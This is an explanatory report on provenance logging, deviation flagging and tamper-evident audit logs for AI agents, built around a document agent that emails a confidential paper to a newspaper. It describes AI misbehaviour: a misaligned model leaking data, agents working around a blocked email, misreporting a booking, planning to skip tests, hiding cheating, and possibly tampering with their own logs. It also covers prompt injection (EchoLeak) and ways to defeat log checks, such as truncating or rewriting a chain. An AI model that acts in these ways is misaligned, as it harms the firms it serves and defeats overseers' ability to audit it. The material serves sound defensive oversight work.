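# Provenance Logging and Deviation Flagging for Detecting Misaligned or Hostile Behaviour in Deployed AI Systems

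## What provenance logging and deviation flagging do

A provenance log records what an AI system did, on whose authority it acted, which inputs it used, which software versions were running and what changed as a result. Deviation flagging compares these records with a baseline, which is a description of expected behaviour, and marks the differences for a person or another program to review. Companies use the two together on deployed AI agents so that they can notice when an agent does something its developer or user did not intend, and establish afterwards what happened.

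*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an agent as a system that can make plans to achieve goals, carry out multi-step tasks and act on its environment, for instance by creating files or delegating work to other agents, "with little to no human oversight". Logs are needed because this oversight is missing. A chatbot's user reads the answer before anything happens in the world, but an agent, as *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) points out, may take several consequential actions in quick succession before any human notices.

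### Origins

Provenance logging and deviation flagging both come from computer security and are older than language models. Provenance logging began with the worry that an intruder could edit a machine's log to remove the evidence. *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1999) addressed this problem, and current work on agents still relies on it, partly for the limit it set. Once an attacker controls the machine that writes the log, nobody can guarantee that new entries are true, so the protection covers only what the machine wrote before then. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) adopts the same limit for a system that records agents' actions.

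Deviation flagging goes back to intrusion detection. Dorothy Denning's *An Intrusion-Detection Model* (1987) proposed building statistical profiles of how people normally used a computer system and searching the audit records for departures from them. She assumed that someone exploiting the system would use it abnormally. Deviation flagging still depends on that assumption, but many unusual actions are harmless and harmful ones can look routine.

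Proposals for "visibility" applied these ideas to AI agents. Chan and colleagues defined visibility as information about who uses agents, where, how and why. They assessed identifiers that mark an action as an agent's, real-time monitoring that flags problematic behaviour, and activity logs that help investigators attribute incidents. *Governing AI Agents* (2025), which makes a legal case for visibility, notes that developers can design AI agents to record their own activities automatically and in detail, which is an advantage over human agents. It also notes that AI agents work too fast and at too large a scale for traditional monitoring.

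Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to allow automatic recording of events, starting in December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. But it does not specify which records would settle a particular claim about a system. Zhao (2026) tries to fill this gap in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*.

### The document agent

Zhao works through a simple invented case. A firm has a document agent that is allowed to read one folder of papers on a legal matter, summarise it and email documents. An employee asks the agent to summarise the folder and send the summary to the firm's outside lawyer.

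Two pieces of software do this job, a language model and a harness. The model produces text and cannot open a file or send an email by itself. The harness is the program around the model. It passes the employee's request to the model, carries out the model's tool calls and returns the results. A tool call is a request for an action, and consists of the name of a tool and its arguments. For an email, the arguments are the recipient, the text and any attachment. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for engineers who test these systems, notes that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the harness and the model together. The harness usually writes the log as well. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) audited sixteen agent frameworks and found that only the harness wrote the log in every one.

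A run is one execution of the task, from first instruction to last action. A trace is the ordered record of the run's actions and their results. For the document agent, the trace would start with the employee's request, followed by a call that lists the folder, then a call for each file and the contents returned. The model's draft summary would come next, followed by the email call, the mail system's reply and a closing message to the employee.

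A provenance log adds information that a bare trace may lack, such as the identity of the signed-in employee, the approval for the email and the version of the model in use. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) likewise defines an audit trail as linking technical provenance with approvals, waivers and the people responsible for them. It also requires the trail to be tamper-evident, which lets a reader detect later changes but doesn't prevent them.

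### One wrong email, three causes

Suppose the email goes to a newspaper instead of the lawyer, with a confidential paper attached. In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) begin with a similar incident, in which the recipient of an agent's email reports the next day that the email disclosed information it should not have. They ask what happened, whether the system complied with policy, and who or what was responsible. Responsibility is the difficult question because very different causes can produce an identical email call.

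The cause may be misalignment, which is behaviour that pursues something other than what the developer or user intended. For example, training might have left the model with a tendency to expose apparent wrongdoing, so that it sends the paper to a journalist although nobody asked for that. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) uses a narrower definition, under which the system *knowingly* causes harm against the developer's intent. However, it defines "knowingly" broadly enough to include a model whose training led it to believe that the developer is mistaken and the harmful action is good.

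Somebody may also be attacking the firm. An employee who wants the paper to leak can tell the agent to send it, which Shah and colleagues call misuse. An outsider without access to the agent can plant an instruction in a document that ends up in the folder. The harness passes the document's text to the model along with the employee's request, and the model may follow either. If it follows the planted instruction, the employee who started the run and the developer are both innocent.

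Ordinary malfunctions happen without bad intent from anyone, as when an address book returns the wrong contact and the model uses it. Shah and colleagues call such cases mistakes. Their example is an agent that runs a power grid and overloads a line because it lacks the information that the line needs maintenance.

These categories can overlap. Chan and colleagues list adversarial attacks alongside design flaws as reasons an agent malfunctions. Shah and colleagues sort cases by which actor, if any, has bad intent, and acknowledge that their categories overlap. Sorting by intent helps the firm choose whether to discipline an employee, clean out a folder, repair an address book or withdraw a model. It is less useful for reading a log, because log entries don't record intent.

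A log can record how the newspaper's address reached the email call. If a planted instruction caused the email, the address should appear in a file the agent opened earlier in the run. If a hostile employee caused it, the address would be in the request, and if a faulty address book did, it would be in a lookup result. If the address appears nowhere before the call, that is weak evidence against the model. A harness that failed to record the address lookup would leave the same gap, and a misaligned model could instead use an address it found in the folder, which would leave no gap.

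### From record to response

The work falls into six steps.

1. Record: the harness takes the instructions, tool calls and results of a run and writes them down as ordered entries.
2. Protect: a sealing program takes those entries and adds fingerprints or signatures, which produces a log whose later alteration an auditor can detect.
3. Compare: a detector takes the log and a baseline and produces a list of deviations, meaning differences between the two, whatever their cause.
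4. Flag: a rule takes the deviations and sends those that matter enough to a reviewer.
5. Trace: an investigator takes a flagged action and the entries that led up to it and produces an account of its probable cause.
6. Respond: the operator takes that account and blocks the action, pauses the agent, revokes its access or refers the decision to someone senior.

How well deviation flagging works depends largely on the baseline. For the document agent, the baseline might be an explicit rule, such as "a person must approve every external email with an attachment", or a statistical picture of where past emails went. Chetan Arora, who directs education in software systems and cybersecurity at Monash University, told The Indian Express that "a monitoring system can only be as good as the boundary it checks against". He worries that organisations are deploying agents without specifying what the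 agents may do, so their dashboards check against an unwritten sense of good behaviour.

Arora's example of a red flag is an agent that meets a refusal and then tries another way. A detector needs to see the whole run to spot this, as an example from Nian and colleagues shows. An agent tries to send an email, a policy check blocks it, and the agent retries with altered content, which a human approves. An auditor who sees only the final email cannot tell whether the agent complied with the policy or worked around it.

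A deviation does not by itself show misbehaviour. If the firm hires a second lawyer, the first email to her will differ from every email before it. The reviewer's job is to clear such cases, but a system that flags too many of them will exhaust its reviewers.

The steps do not always run in this order. A monitor can hold the email call until a reviewer has looked at it, so that the response comes before both the harm and the investigation. Chan and colleagues stress that real-time monitoring does not need a stored log, just as a filter on a messaging service can delete a harmful message without keeping the conversation. In 2024, some cloud providers already offered business customers monitoring for abuse with no lasting record of inputs and outputs. Customers have good reason to want this, because if an agent does much of a person's work, its log is in effect a log of that person. But without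 a lasting record, an investigator has little or nothing to trace once something has gone wrong.

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CatchBench*, a benchmark for methods of auditing agents, divide the checks by how much of the run exists at the time. Before the run there is only the configuration, which might reveal that the document agent can email any address in the world although its task involves one lawyer. That would be worth fixing, but it says nothing about what the agent later sent. During the run a monitor sees a growing part of the trace, and has to judge it without knowing the outcome. The complete trace is available only afterwards. Zhao and colleagues also give the best reason for treating logging and flagging as one subject. When an auditing method scores badly, the method may be weak or the record may be too thin, and the score alone cannot separate the two. A firm that buys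 a better detector to solve a logging problem will be disappointed. (Threat modelling, the analysis of who or what could cause harm and by which routes, is a different exercise and usually comes before deployment.)

### Unaltered, complete, truthful, informative

Calling a log reliable can mean that nobody has changed it, that it leaves nothing out, that its entries are true, or that the entries contain enough to answer a question. Financial auditors have long distinguished some of these meanings. Zhao borrows the distinction in ISA 315, an international auditing standard, between *occurrence* (the recorded events happened) and *completeness* (every event reached the record). For agents, all four need to be distinguished, because a log can lack any one of these properties and still have the other three.

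A log has integrity if it has not been altered. The usual way to make alterations detectable is a hash chain, in which each entry contains a short fingerprint of the one before. If an administrator moves the document agent's log to a new server and converts every timestamp from local time to universal time, every entry is still true and none is missing, but the log has been altered and its fingerprints no longer match. An auditor then has to trust the administrator that only the time format changed.

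A log can be intact and still be incomplete. In Zhao's example, the agent's signed and hash-chained log passes verification and lists three external emails with attachments. The firm's mail gateway, which every external email must pass through, recorded four. The agent may have sent the fourth outside its logged path, the log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the same account. The three verified entries don't show which of these happened. The discrepancy is visible only because the gateway is a second writer, a component outside the harness that keeps its own record.

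The example is constructed, but the failure occurs in practice. Dai and colleagues ran an unmodified copy of SWE-agent, a widely used harness for programming tasks. In 19 of 28 runs with one vendor's model, SWE-agent's records lacked tool calls that the model had made. They found nothing false in the records and no sign of a gap. Bindschaedler and colleagues state that completeness is not a goal of their own recorder, which guarantees only the integrity of events that reach it.

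An intact log can still be false in two ways. First, the harness may record something that never happened. Dai and colleagues deliberately made a harness do this in 14 runs by inserting a sentence the model had not produced. The harness's own hash chain verified every time, as designed, because nobody had changed the entries after the harness wrote them. Second, the harness may accurately record a false statement by the model. Anthropic gives the example of a flight-booking agent that reports a booking in its last message when the airline's database contains no reservation. The document agent's closing line, "I have sent the summary to your lawyer", could also be false, so somebody has to check the gateway to confirm it.

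Some frameworks for judging logs do not make this distinction. Nian and colleagues propose five conditions for a defensible audit: the auditor can recover the actions, see the phases of the run in which they occurred, decide whether they complied with policy, attribute responsibility, and trust the integrity of the evidence. They argue persuasively that each condition can fail while the others hold. But their integrity scale runs from no protection to signed entries, so it grades how well a log resists undetected change after it is written, and a harness that signed entries it had fabricated would get the top grade.

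Finally, a log can be unaltered, accurate and include every action, yet still be useless because its entries omit details an auditor needs. Nian and colleagues describe an agent that queries a database, with a log that records the call but not the query or the data returned. They separately measure the share of relevant actions that appear in the log and the share of required fields an auditor can recover from each entry. If a policy depends on a field that no relevant entry contains, an auditor can't determine from the log whether the agent complied, however many events were recorded. For example, if the entries read "email sent" but don't name the recipient, the auditor can't tell whether any email left the firm.

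## What the log records and where it is captured

To find out how a newspaper's address got into an email call, an investigator needs a log that contains more than the call itself. Bindschaedler and colleagues propose an Agent Flight Recorder that writes one event for each action. Each event has eight fields covering the model's proposal, the checks on it, what ran, what changed, and where the inputs, software and authority came from.

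### Eight fields for one email

In an example where nothing goes wrong, the document agent emails a summary to the outside lawyer on 4 March 2026. The firm's policy, P-7, requires a signed-in person to approve the recipient and the attachment before such an email is sent. The approval takes the form of a grant, a permission issued by an authorization server that is separate from the agent. In the table below, the policy, the approver, the times and the agent's version come from Zhao's constructed records, and the other entries are illustrative.

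| Field | Entry for the email |
|---|---|
| Intent | The model proposes the email tool, with the lawyer's address and the summary as arguments |
| Policy evaluation | P-7, version 3; verdict: allow |
| Human approval | User "alvarez" approved grant g-5531 at 10:02:11 |
| Execution | The email call as it ran at 10:02:14, with its exact recipient and attachment |
| Effects | The mail system's reply: accepted |
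| Context provenance | Fingerprints of the files the agent read; the address-book result; environment: production |
| Code provenance | Fingerprints of the agent program (version 2.4.1) and of the email tool's wrapper |
| Delegation provenance | Empty, because no other agent requested the email |

The intent and execution fields will usually match, but they differ when software between the model and the tool changes the call. Suppose the model proposes an email to "outside counsel", and the tool's wrapper looks that name up in a faulty address book that returns a newspaper's address. The intent field would contain "outside counsel" and the execution field would contain the newspaper's address, so the investigator would check the address book first.

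The policy field records each guardrail that checked the proposal, its verdict (allow, deny or escalate) and the version of the policy in force. An auditor who reads the log in June needs that version to judge an email from March by the rules that applied then.

The recorder stores the approver's identity, the time of approval and the prompt that the approver saw. The prompt matters because a person who clicked "yes" under "Send the summary?" may never have seen who would receive it. Any program can write a name into a text field, so a name alone doesn't prove who approved the action. For production use, Bindschaedler and colleagues recommend that the approval field carry a cryptographic signature or token that ties the approver to the specific action.

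The log records effects as the tool returned them, not as the agent described them. The tool's result may still differ from the final outcome, since a mail system can accept a message that later bounces. Context provenance is also limited, because a file's fingerprint establishes which version the agent read, even if somebody edited the file afterwards, but doesn't show which sentence in it affected the model.

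If another company's agent had asked the document agent to send the summary, the delegation field would contain the requesting agent's identity, the fingerprint of the matching event in that agent's log, and the scope of the authority it passed on.

The eight fields omit some information that would help investigators find the cause of an incident. Code provenance covers the agent program, the tool wrappers and any loaded packages, but the published description does not mention the model. A provider could therefore replace the model without changing the agent program, and every fingerprint would stay the same. The description also has no explicit field for the employee's request, since context provenance covers retrieved sources and tool outputs. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) recommend in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* that developers keep the user's prompts and the developer's standing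 instructions to the model, and that incident reports identify the exact model version. They also ask for settings such as the random seed, because investigators may need to run the incident again.

### Five capture points

No single component is well placed to fill in all eight fields. The harness comes closest, because the request, the model's output and the tool results all pass through it. It can record failed attempts and retries that leave no trace anywhere else. But if the agent starts a script that sends an email, the harness may record only the command that started the script.

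The harness is also an unreliable source of evidence about approvals. In Zhao's case, the agent emails an attachment to a press address on 6 March, two days after the email to the lawyer. The agent's log contains a confirmation from its own chat interface, under alvarez's account, but doesn't identify a grant. This establishes that the interface registered a confirmation under that account, but not that alvarez intended to send the paper to the press.

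An authorization server holds better evidence of approval. Its log shows that alvarez approved the recipient and attachment of the lawyer's email three seconds before the agent sent the email. The log has no matching grant for the press email, so Zhao concludes that the email violated P-7, provided the log is complete for that period. The server cannot show that an email went out, since a grant may go unused, or what the approver understood.

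The firm's mail gateway, an example of a tool gateway, records the delivery, the actual recipient and a fingerprint that it computes from the attachment, so it doesn't depend on the harness for any of these. It has no access to the employee's request or the files the agent read. If the agent shares an account with people, the gateway may not identify the sender, so Zhao recommends that it also record which client program sent each message. A gateway also doesn't record actions that don't pass through it.

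The model provider, the company that runs the model on its servers, receives whatever the harness sends to the model and generates every reply. Its records can show a tool call that the harness failed to log. They don't show whether the harness carried out the call, and they include the call's effects only if the harness sends the results back. The records may also be gone by the time anyone asks for them. In 2025, according to Ezell and colleagues, Anthropic kept business customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years after detecting a violation of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered approved customers agreements under which they stored nothing by default, unless the law required it. A firm with such an agreement has to rely on its own logs.

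The operating system can record which programs started, which files they opened and which network connections they made, even for the script that the harness missed. On Linux, developers can use eBPF, which runs small monitoring programs inside the core of the operating system. Bindschaedler and colleagues cite a tamper-evident logger that uses eBPF, though their own recorder does not. Operating-system records are much lower-level than the terms of a policy. They might show that a program opened an encrypted connection to a mail server, but not the recipient's address, which is encrypted. If the email tool runs on another company's machine, the firm's operating system records even less. Operating-system logs are therefore good for discovering unexplained activity but poor for deciding whether an email complied with P-7.

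An auditor needs to know which entries belong to the same action to combine these records. Zhao's records use a correlation identifier, a label that every component attaches to its entry for a given email. For the lawyer's email, the agent, server and gateway logs show the same recipient and attachment, and their times fall within four seconds of each other. For a later email, the agent's log contains no identifier or reference to a grant, and the firm lost the server's log for that hour in a storage migration. Zhao treats compliance for that email as undecidable. Somebody may have approved it, so reporting a violation would be a mistake, although losing the log is also a failure.

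### The dispute over the model's reasoning

Many models write out intermediate reasoning, or a chain of thought, before they act. Bindschaedler and colleagues record the action that the model proposes but deliberately exclude this reasoning from their events. They argue that reasoning is not stable enough to record because it varies between providers and model versions, that logging it raises privacy and intellectual-property concerns, and that providers' contracts may forbid customers from doing so.

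Ezell and colleagues want developers to retain reasoning traces. They sort the causes of incidents into problems with how developers built the system, problems with its circumstances (such as a planted instruction), and errors in how the agent handled its task. In their scheme, a reasoning trace can help identify all three, while a user's prompt helps identify only problems with the system's circumstances.

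Ezell and colleagues use EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, as their case study. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions and make Copilot disclose private data without the user doing anything. Ezell and colleagues could not determine from public information whether Copilot failed to distinguish the hidden commands from the user's requests, or identified them as malicious and complied anyway. These two faults probably need different repairs, but they could produce the same sequence of actions. The reasoning trace might show which one occurred.

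Written reasoning might also mislead because, as Ezell and colleagues acknowledge, it does not always match the process that produced the action. They also cite an OpenAI experiment in which penalising a model for reasoning about cheating could lead it to hide the behaviour. But in an evaluation of one OpenAI agent, the chain of thought contained an explicit plan to cheat by skipping tests of its code. Incriminating reasoning is therefore a useful lead, but its absence does not rule out misbehaviour.

 

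As for the Flight Recorder's objections, instability makes reasoning hard to compare across model versions, but this matters little to someone investigating a single run. The privacy objection applies equally to the confidential papers in the folder, which the Flight Recorder encrypts. A contract that forbids logging is a real obstacle, so a firm that expects to investigate incidents should check for one before choosing a provider.

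*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a logging format with an optional fingerprint of the reasoning. An auditor can use the fingerprint to check reasoning text that is produced later, but it can't help find a cause if nobody kept the text.

### Private data and selective disclosure

A log detailed enough to explain the press email contains the confidential paper, the employee's request and perhaps the names of the firm's clients. Ezell and colleagues suggest that incident reports include redacted logs and that developers keep the complete logs for a limited period, extended if an investigation needs more time. They would allow longer storage where incidents are more likely or more severe, for instance when an agent can make purchases from a user's account.

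Sharif's format keeps raw personal data out of the log. The entry for a tool call contains the tool's name and a fingerprint of the arguments. This protects the client, but an auditor can't read the email's recipient from the entry and can only check whether a copy of the email from elsewhere matches the fingerprint.

The Flight Recorder splits each event into a payload and a short log record. It encrypts the payload, which contains the eight fields, and stores it separately. The log record contains the payload's fingerprint, an event identifier and a few unencrypted details, such as the tool's name and the time. Anyone who can read the log can therefore see that the agent sent an email at 10:02, but not who received it.

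Each payload has its own key, which the recorder derives in two steps. It groups events into batches called epochs, of 100 events each in most of the experiments. HKDF, a standard one-way function for deriving keys, then turns a master secret into a key for each epoch, and each epoch key into a key for every event in it:

epoch key = HKDF(master secret, epoch identifier)

event key = HKDF(epoch key, event identifier)

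If an auditor is investigating three events out of a thousand, the firm hands over three event keys. The auditor decrypts those payloads, computes their fingerprints and compares them with the ones in the log. A match shows that the firm has supplied the payloads it recorded. Because the function is one-way, the auditor cannot compute the epoch key from an event key, and the other 997 payloads stay private.

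This protection fails if the auditor obtains an epoch key, for example through a subpoena. The log contains the event identifiers, so the auditor can use the epoch key to derive the key to every event in that epoch, including those unrelated to the investigation. Bindschaedler and colleagues therefore claim selective disclosure only for audits in which the firm cooperates and chooses what to release. They suggest that later systems could use zero-knowledge proofs, which would let a firm prove that an event complied with a policy without revealing the event's contents.

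The same arrangement complicates deletion, because a firm that deletes one event's key can derive it again from the epoch key and still read the payload. Bindschaedler and colleagues say that the firm must destroy or re-encrypt the epoch's key material. By the same reasoning, it must also make sure that it can't regenerate the epoch key from the master secret. They don't claim that this kind of erasure satisfies European data-protection law.

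### What the law and the standards require

Article 12 of the EU AI Act applies only to high-risk systems. Whether an agent is high-risk depends on its use or on the product that contains it, so the document agent may not be covered. According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, covered systems must be capable of recording throughout their lifetime. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, a law firm's copy of the text, adds that the logs must help to identify risks and substantial modifications, and support monitoring once the system is on the market and in use.

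These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because standards and national authorities were not ready. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of a use listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to those covered by the product legislation in Annex I.

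Systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly. The exemption extends to new units of the same type and model. An agent that receives frequent updates could lose the exemption sooner than a fixed product, depending on which updates count as significant. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not the design changes.

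Two formal standards on logging are close to completion. The international one, ISO/IEC 24970, covers common capabilities and requirements for logging events in AI systems, according to the *Artificial intelligence* project page of DIN, the German standards institute. Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* (2026) reported in June that the standard had reached the final-draft stage. Zhao found it still at that stage in September; ISO's record had listed it at 50.20, the code for the final-draft ballot, since 28 August.

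The European standard, prEN 18229-1, is the logging part of CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). The European standards bodies sent the draft to their members for comment from 28 May to 27 July, according to the Serbian standards institute's project record, ISS's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). Zhao found the draft listed as "Under Approval" on 29 September. Neither standard was final when last checked.

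The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, hosts both individual drafts, which anyone can submit, and working-group drafts, which an IETF group has adopted as its own work. Working-group drafts have much higher standing, but neither kind creates a legal duty.

*AI Identity Management System* (AIMS) is a working-group draft from September 2026. As Zhao describes it, AIMS requires tamper-evident audit records and does not accept a confirmation in an agent's interface as sufficient authorization by itself. Its seven minimum audit fields include the action requested but not the arguments that determine its effect, so a log could meet the minimum without recording an email's recipient. Zhao proposes adding those arguments, and asks standard setters to have each deployment name a second writer for every class of consequential action.

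Sharif's *Agent Audit Trail* is an individual draft, dated 29 March 2026, with no formal standing in the IETF. It expired on 29 September. It requires eleven fields in every record, including the agent's identity and version, the type of action and the outcome, but leaves the model's identifier optional. Its account of the law is unreliable. It gives the old August 2026 date and wrongly claims that Article 12(2) requires logs to conform to recognised standards.

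## How tampering with a log is made detectable

After the confidential paper reaches the newspaper, an intruder might want to remove the planted instruction from the document agent's log, and the firm might want to hide that nobody approved the email. The agent could also alter the log if its tools can write to the disk where the harness stores it. For this reason, *CATP* (Zhou, 2026), a system that records authorization decisions for two coding agents, treats the agent as a possible attacker.

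### Hashes

A cryptographic hash function takes data of any length and returns a short string of fixed length, called a hash, which earlier sections called a fingerprint. The Flight Recorder uses SHA-256, which returns 32 bytes. NIST, the US standards institute, calls such functions secure because nobody can feasibly find a message that produces a given hash, or two different messages that produce the same one. Any change to the message almost certainly changes the hash. An auditor who keeps the hash of a file can therefore use it later to check whether the file has changed, however large the file is.

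The hash protects only the bytes that the recorder feeds into it. Zhou found that the software connecting CATP to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, joined the separate parts of a command with spaces before hashing it. This turned two different commands, one that prints "a b" and one that prints "ab", into the same text, so they had the same hash even though the hash function worked correctly.

The opposite problem occurs when software writes the same content in two ways, for instance with the fields in a different order. The hashes then differ even though nobody has changed the content. Bindschaedler and colleagues avoid this by using a binary format that fixes the order of fields and the encoding of numbers.

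### A chain of four entries

Hashing each entry separately would reveal an edit but not a missing entry. A hash chain therefore includes the previous hash in each new one:

h_i = H(e_i, h_(i-1))

Here e_i is the entry at position i, H is the hash function and h_0 is a fixed starting value. For a short run of the document agent, the chain might look like this:

| Entry | Content | Stored hash |
|---|---|---|
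| e1 | The employee asks for a summary | h1 = H(e1, h0) |
| e2 | The agent reads a file that contains a planted instruction | h2 = H(e2, h1) |
| e3 | The agent emails the paper to the newspaper | h3 = H(e3, h2) |
| e4 | The agent tells the employee that it has finished | h4 = H(e4, h3) |

An auditor starts at the top, recomputes each hash and compares it with the stored one.

Somebody edits e3 to replace the newspaper's address with the lawyer's. The auditor computes H(e3, h2) from the altered entry and gets a value that differs from h3. If the editor also replaces h3 with a matching value, the check at entry 3 passes but the check at entry 4 fails, because the recorder computed h4 from the old h3.

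**Deletion.** Somebody removes e3 and its hash. Entry 4 now follows entry 2, so the auditor computes H(e4, h2), which doesn't match h4.

In a **swap**, someone exchanges e2 and e3 so that the agent seems to have sent the email before it read the planted instruction. This would shift suspicion from the outsider to the model. The check fails at the second position, where the auditor computes H(e3, h1) and the result doesn't match the h3 stored beside e3.

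A hash chain alone does not reveal that entries have been deleted from its end, because no later entry is left to show a mismatch and the chain does not record how long it should be. If somebody removes e3 and e4 along with their hashes, the auditor checks h1 and h2 and finds both correct. The remaining entries form a valid log of an agent that read a file and sent nothing. When Zhou deleted the newest entries of a CATP log, the rest passed the program's own check.

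An attacker can also rewrite the whole chain. The hash function is public and needs no secret, so anyone who can write to the file can edit e3 and then recompute h3 and h4. Dos Santos (2026) concludes in *From Capability to Assurance in Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses* that a chain on its own detects only local edits. To catch a full rewrite, the auditor needs either a secret that the attacker lacks or an old hash stored where the attacker can't reach it.

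### Signatures

The secret is a private key, which the recorder uses to put a digital signature on h4. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. An intruder who edits the file without the private key can recompute the hashes but can't sign the new h4. The auditor has to get the public key from a trustworthy source, since an intruder could otherwise sign the new h4 with a different private key and supply the public key that matches it.

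Signatures don't help much against the firm itself, which owns the private key and can sign a second version of events. They also don't help against an intruder who finds the key on the machine.

A validly signed statement can also contradict the log. CATP issues receipts, which are signed statements about a single decision that an auditor checks against an exported part of the log. Zhou used a test key to sign receipts that each disagreed with their log entry in one field. CATP accepted five of these receipts, which had the wrong decision, tool, reason, policy rule or timestamp. An auditor could therefore have held a validly signed receipt for "allow" when the log entry read "deny". CATP had checked the signature and the log but had not compared these five fields in the receipt with those in the log entry. Once Zhou added the comparisons, CATP rejected all five receipts.

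### Keyed chains with erased keys

In *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, the conference version of their 1999 paper, Schneier and Kelsey address the case where an intruder finds the key. Their scheme changes the key after every entry and destroys the old one.

The logging machine shares a starting key, A_1, with a trusted machine elsewhere. For each entry it computes the chained hash and then a message authentication code (MAC), which is a fingerprint that only someone with the key can compute:

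code_i = MAC(A_i, h_i)

It then derives the next key from the current one and erases the current one:

A_(i+1) = H(A_i)

Suppose an intruder takes over the logging machine after the fourth entry, when the only key left on it is A_5. To change the recipient in e3, the intruder needs a new code under A_3, but can't compute A_3 from A_5 because the hash function can't be reversed. The trusted machine still has A_1, so it can derive every later key and check every code. To close the log, the logging machine writes a final record and erases the last key, after which nobody can alter the log undetected.

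Ma and Tsudik, in *A New Approach to Secure Logging*, found two weaknesses in this scheme. One is that the trusted machine may not notice when an intruder deletes entries from the end of the log. Schneier and Kelsey expected it to notice the next time the two machines communicated, but Ma and Tsudik replied that it can do so only if it knows how many entries there should be. If the intruder deletes e3 and e4, the remaining codes are still valid. The intruder can't add a closing record, because that would require A_3, but a log without one could simply be unfinished. This is less of a problem for an agent that works in short runs than for a server that logs for months. If a run should have ended an hour ago and has no closing record, it is worth investigating, although a crash could also explain the missing record.

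Their other objection is that a reviewer can miss an edit if they check the log before the trusted machine has received a full copy. Suppose the intruder edits e3, recomputes the hashes from there on, leaves the codes for entries 3 and 4 unchanged, and adds a fifth entry with a correct code under A_5. The reviewer recomputes the hashes, finds them consistent, and asks the trusted machine to check only the last code, which is valid. The trusted machine detects the edit only if it also checks the codes for entries 3 and 4.

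Ma and Tsudik instead fold all the signatures into one combined signature and erase the individual ones. An intruder who drops e4 would have to remove its signature from the combined one, which is computationally infeasible. The intruder could still discard the whole log and start again, so the scheme also has opening and closing records. *Logcrypt* (Holt and Seamons, 2005) uses public-key cryptography so that a person can check a log without having the secret needed to write one. According to Ma and Tsudik, this approach still doesn't detect when entries are missing from the end of a log.

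### Merkle trees

Hash chains are slow to check. To prove that an entry belongs to a long chain, the firm must supply everything between that entry and a hash the auditor already trusts. Crosby and Wallach, in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, estimated that such a proof could take 800 megabytes for a log of 80 million events. Their prototype, which uses a tree of hashes, needed 3 kilobytes.

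A Merkle tree combines the hashes of all the entries into a single hash, called the root. With eight entries, the recorder hashes each entry, then hashes the results together in pairs (1 with 2, 3 with 4, and so on), which leaves four hashes. It repeats the pairing to get two hashes, and then the root. A change to any entry changes the root.

Suppose the firm wants to prove that entry 3 is in the log without revealing the other seven. It gives the auditor entry 3 and three hashes:

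1. The auditor hashes entry 3 and combines the result with the hash of entry 4.
2. The auditor combines that with the hash covering entries 1 and 2.
3. The auditor combines that with the hash covering entries 5 to 8 and compares the result with the root.

Each extra hash doubles the number of entries the tree can hold, so eight entries need three hashes and a million need 20 (2 to the power of 20 is 1,048,576). At 32 bytes each, 20 hashes take up 640 bytes.

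A tree can also show that a log has only grown. *Verifiable data structures*, transparency.dev's guide to this kind of log, gives the example of a log that grows from three records to four. The auditor saved the root when there were three records. The log's operator now supplies one hash covering records 1 and 2, one for record 3 and one for record 4. The auditor can rebuild the old root from the first two hashes and the new root from all three. If both match, the first three records are unchanged and in the same order.

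The check works only if the auditor has kept the old root. Otherwise, according to transparency.dev, an operator could alter a record and recompute the whole tree without detection. Crosby and Wallach argue that a log is tamper-evident only if people audit it. They also want auditors to exchange the roots they receive, because a dishonest operator could show each auditor a different history.

### Anchoring

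Anchoring puts a copy of the root where the log's writer can't change it. The Flight Recorder builds one Merkle tree for each epoch, the batch of events introduced in the previous section, and links the epochs together:

R_t = H(M_t, R_(t-1))

M_t is the Merkle root of epoch t, and R_t is the epoch root, which the recorder sends to the anchor. The first epoch has no previous epoch root, so 32 zero bytes are used instead. If somebody deletes epoch 5, the auditor can't connect epoch 6 to epoch 4, because the anchored R_6 depends on R_5. The anchor reveals nothing about the emails, since it receives only hashes and a few details such as the epoch number and the time.

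The choice of anchor is mainly a choice of whom to trust.

| Anchor | Whom or what the auditor must trust | What the parties must agree on beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Write-once storage | Whoever controls the device, and the device itself | That the storage is acceptable evidence |
| Timestamp service, which signs a hash with the current time | The service's operator | Which service to use |
| Transparency log, a Merkle-tree log open to outside checks | The log's operator, unless others keep and compare its roots | Which log to use |
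| Public blockchain | That the chain stays available and keeps confirmed records | Nothing about where to store the root |

Write-once storage is the oldest of these methods, and it can prevent deletion as well as reveal it. Schneier and Kelsey mention writable CDs and paper printouts, and recall that Cliff Stoll once attached a printer to a networked computer for this purpose. But the firm usually owns the device, and Crosby and Wallach point out that the security of commercial write-once appliances depends on their correct operation.

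Transparency logs have long been used outside AI. The IETF's *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (2021) describes public logs of the certificates that identify websites. A log issues a signed timestamp when it accepts a certificate. If the log can't later prove that it includes the certificate, the timestamp is evidence that the log malfunctioned or its operator cheated.

Bindschaedler and colleagues chose a public blockchain, but they consider it worth the complexity only when companies end up in a dispute without having agreed on anyone to trust. For a company's internal audits, they consider a hash chain with write-once storage sufficient. If two companies have already agreed on an auditor, a timestamp service or transparency log may be cheaper and simpler. Companies that use a blockchain to settle a dispute still need to know which account belongs to the recorder, and somebody must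 have kept the log itself, because the root alone proves only that a log existed.

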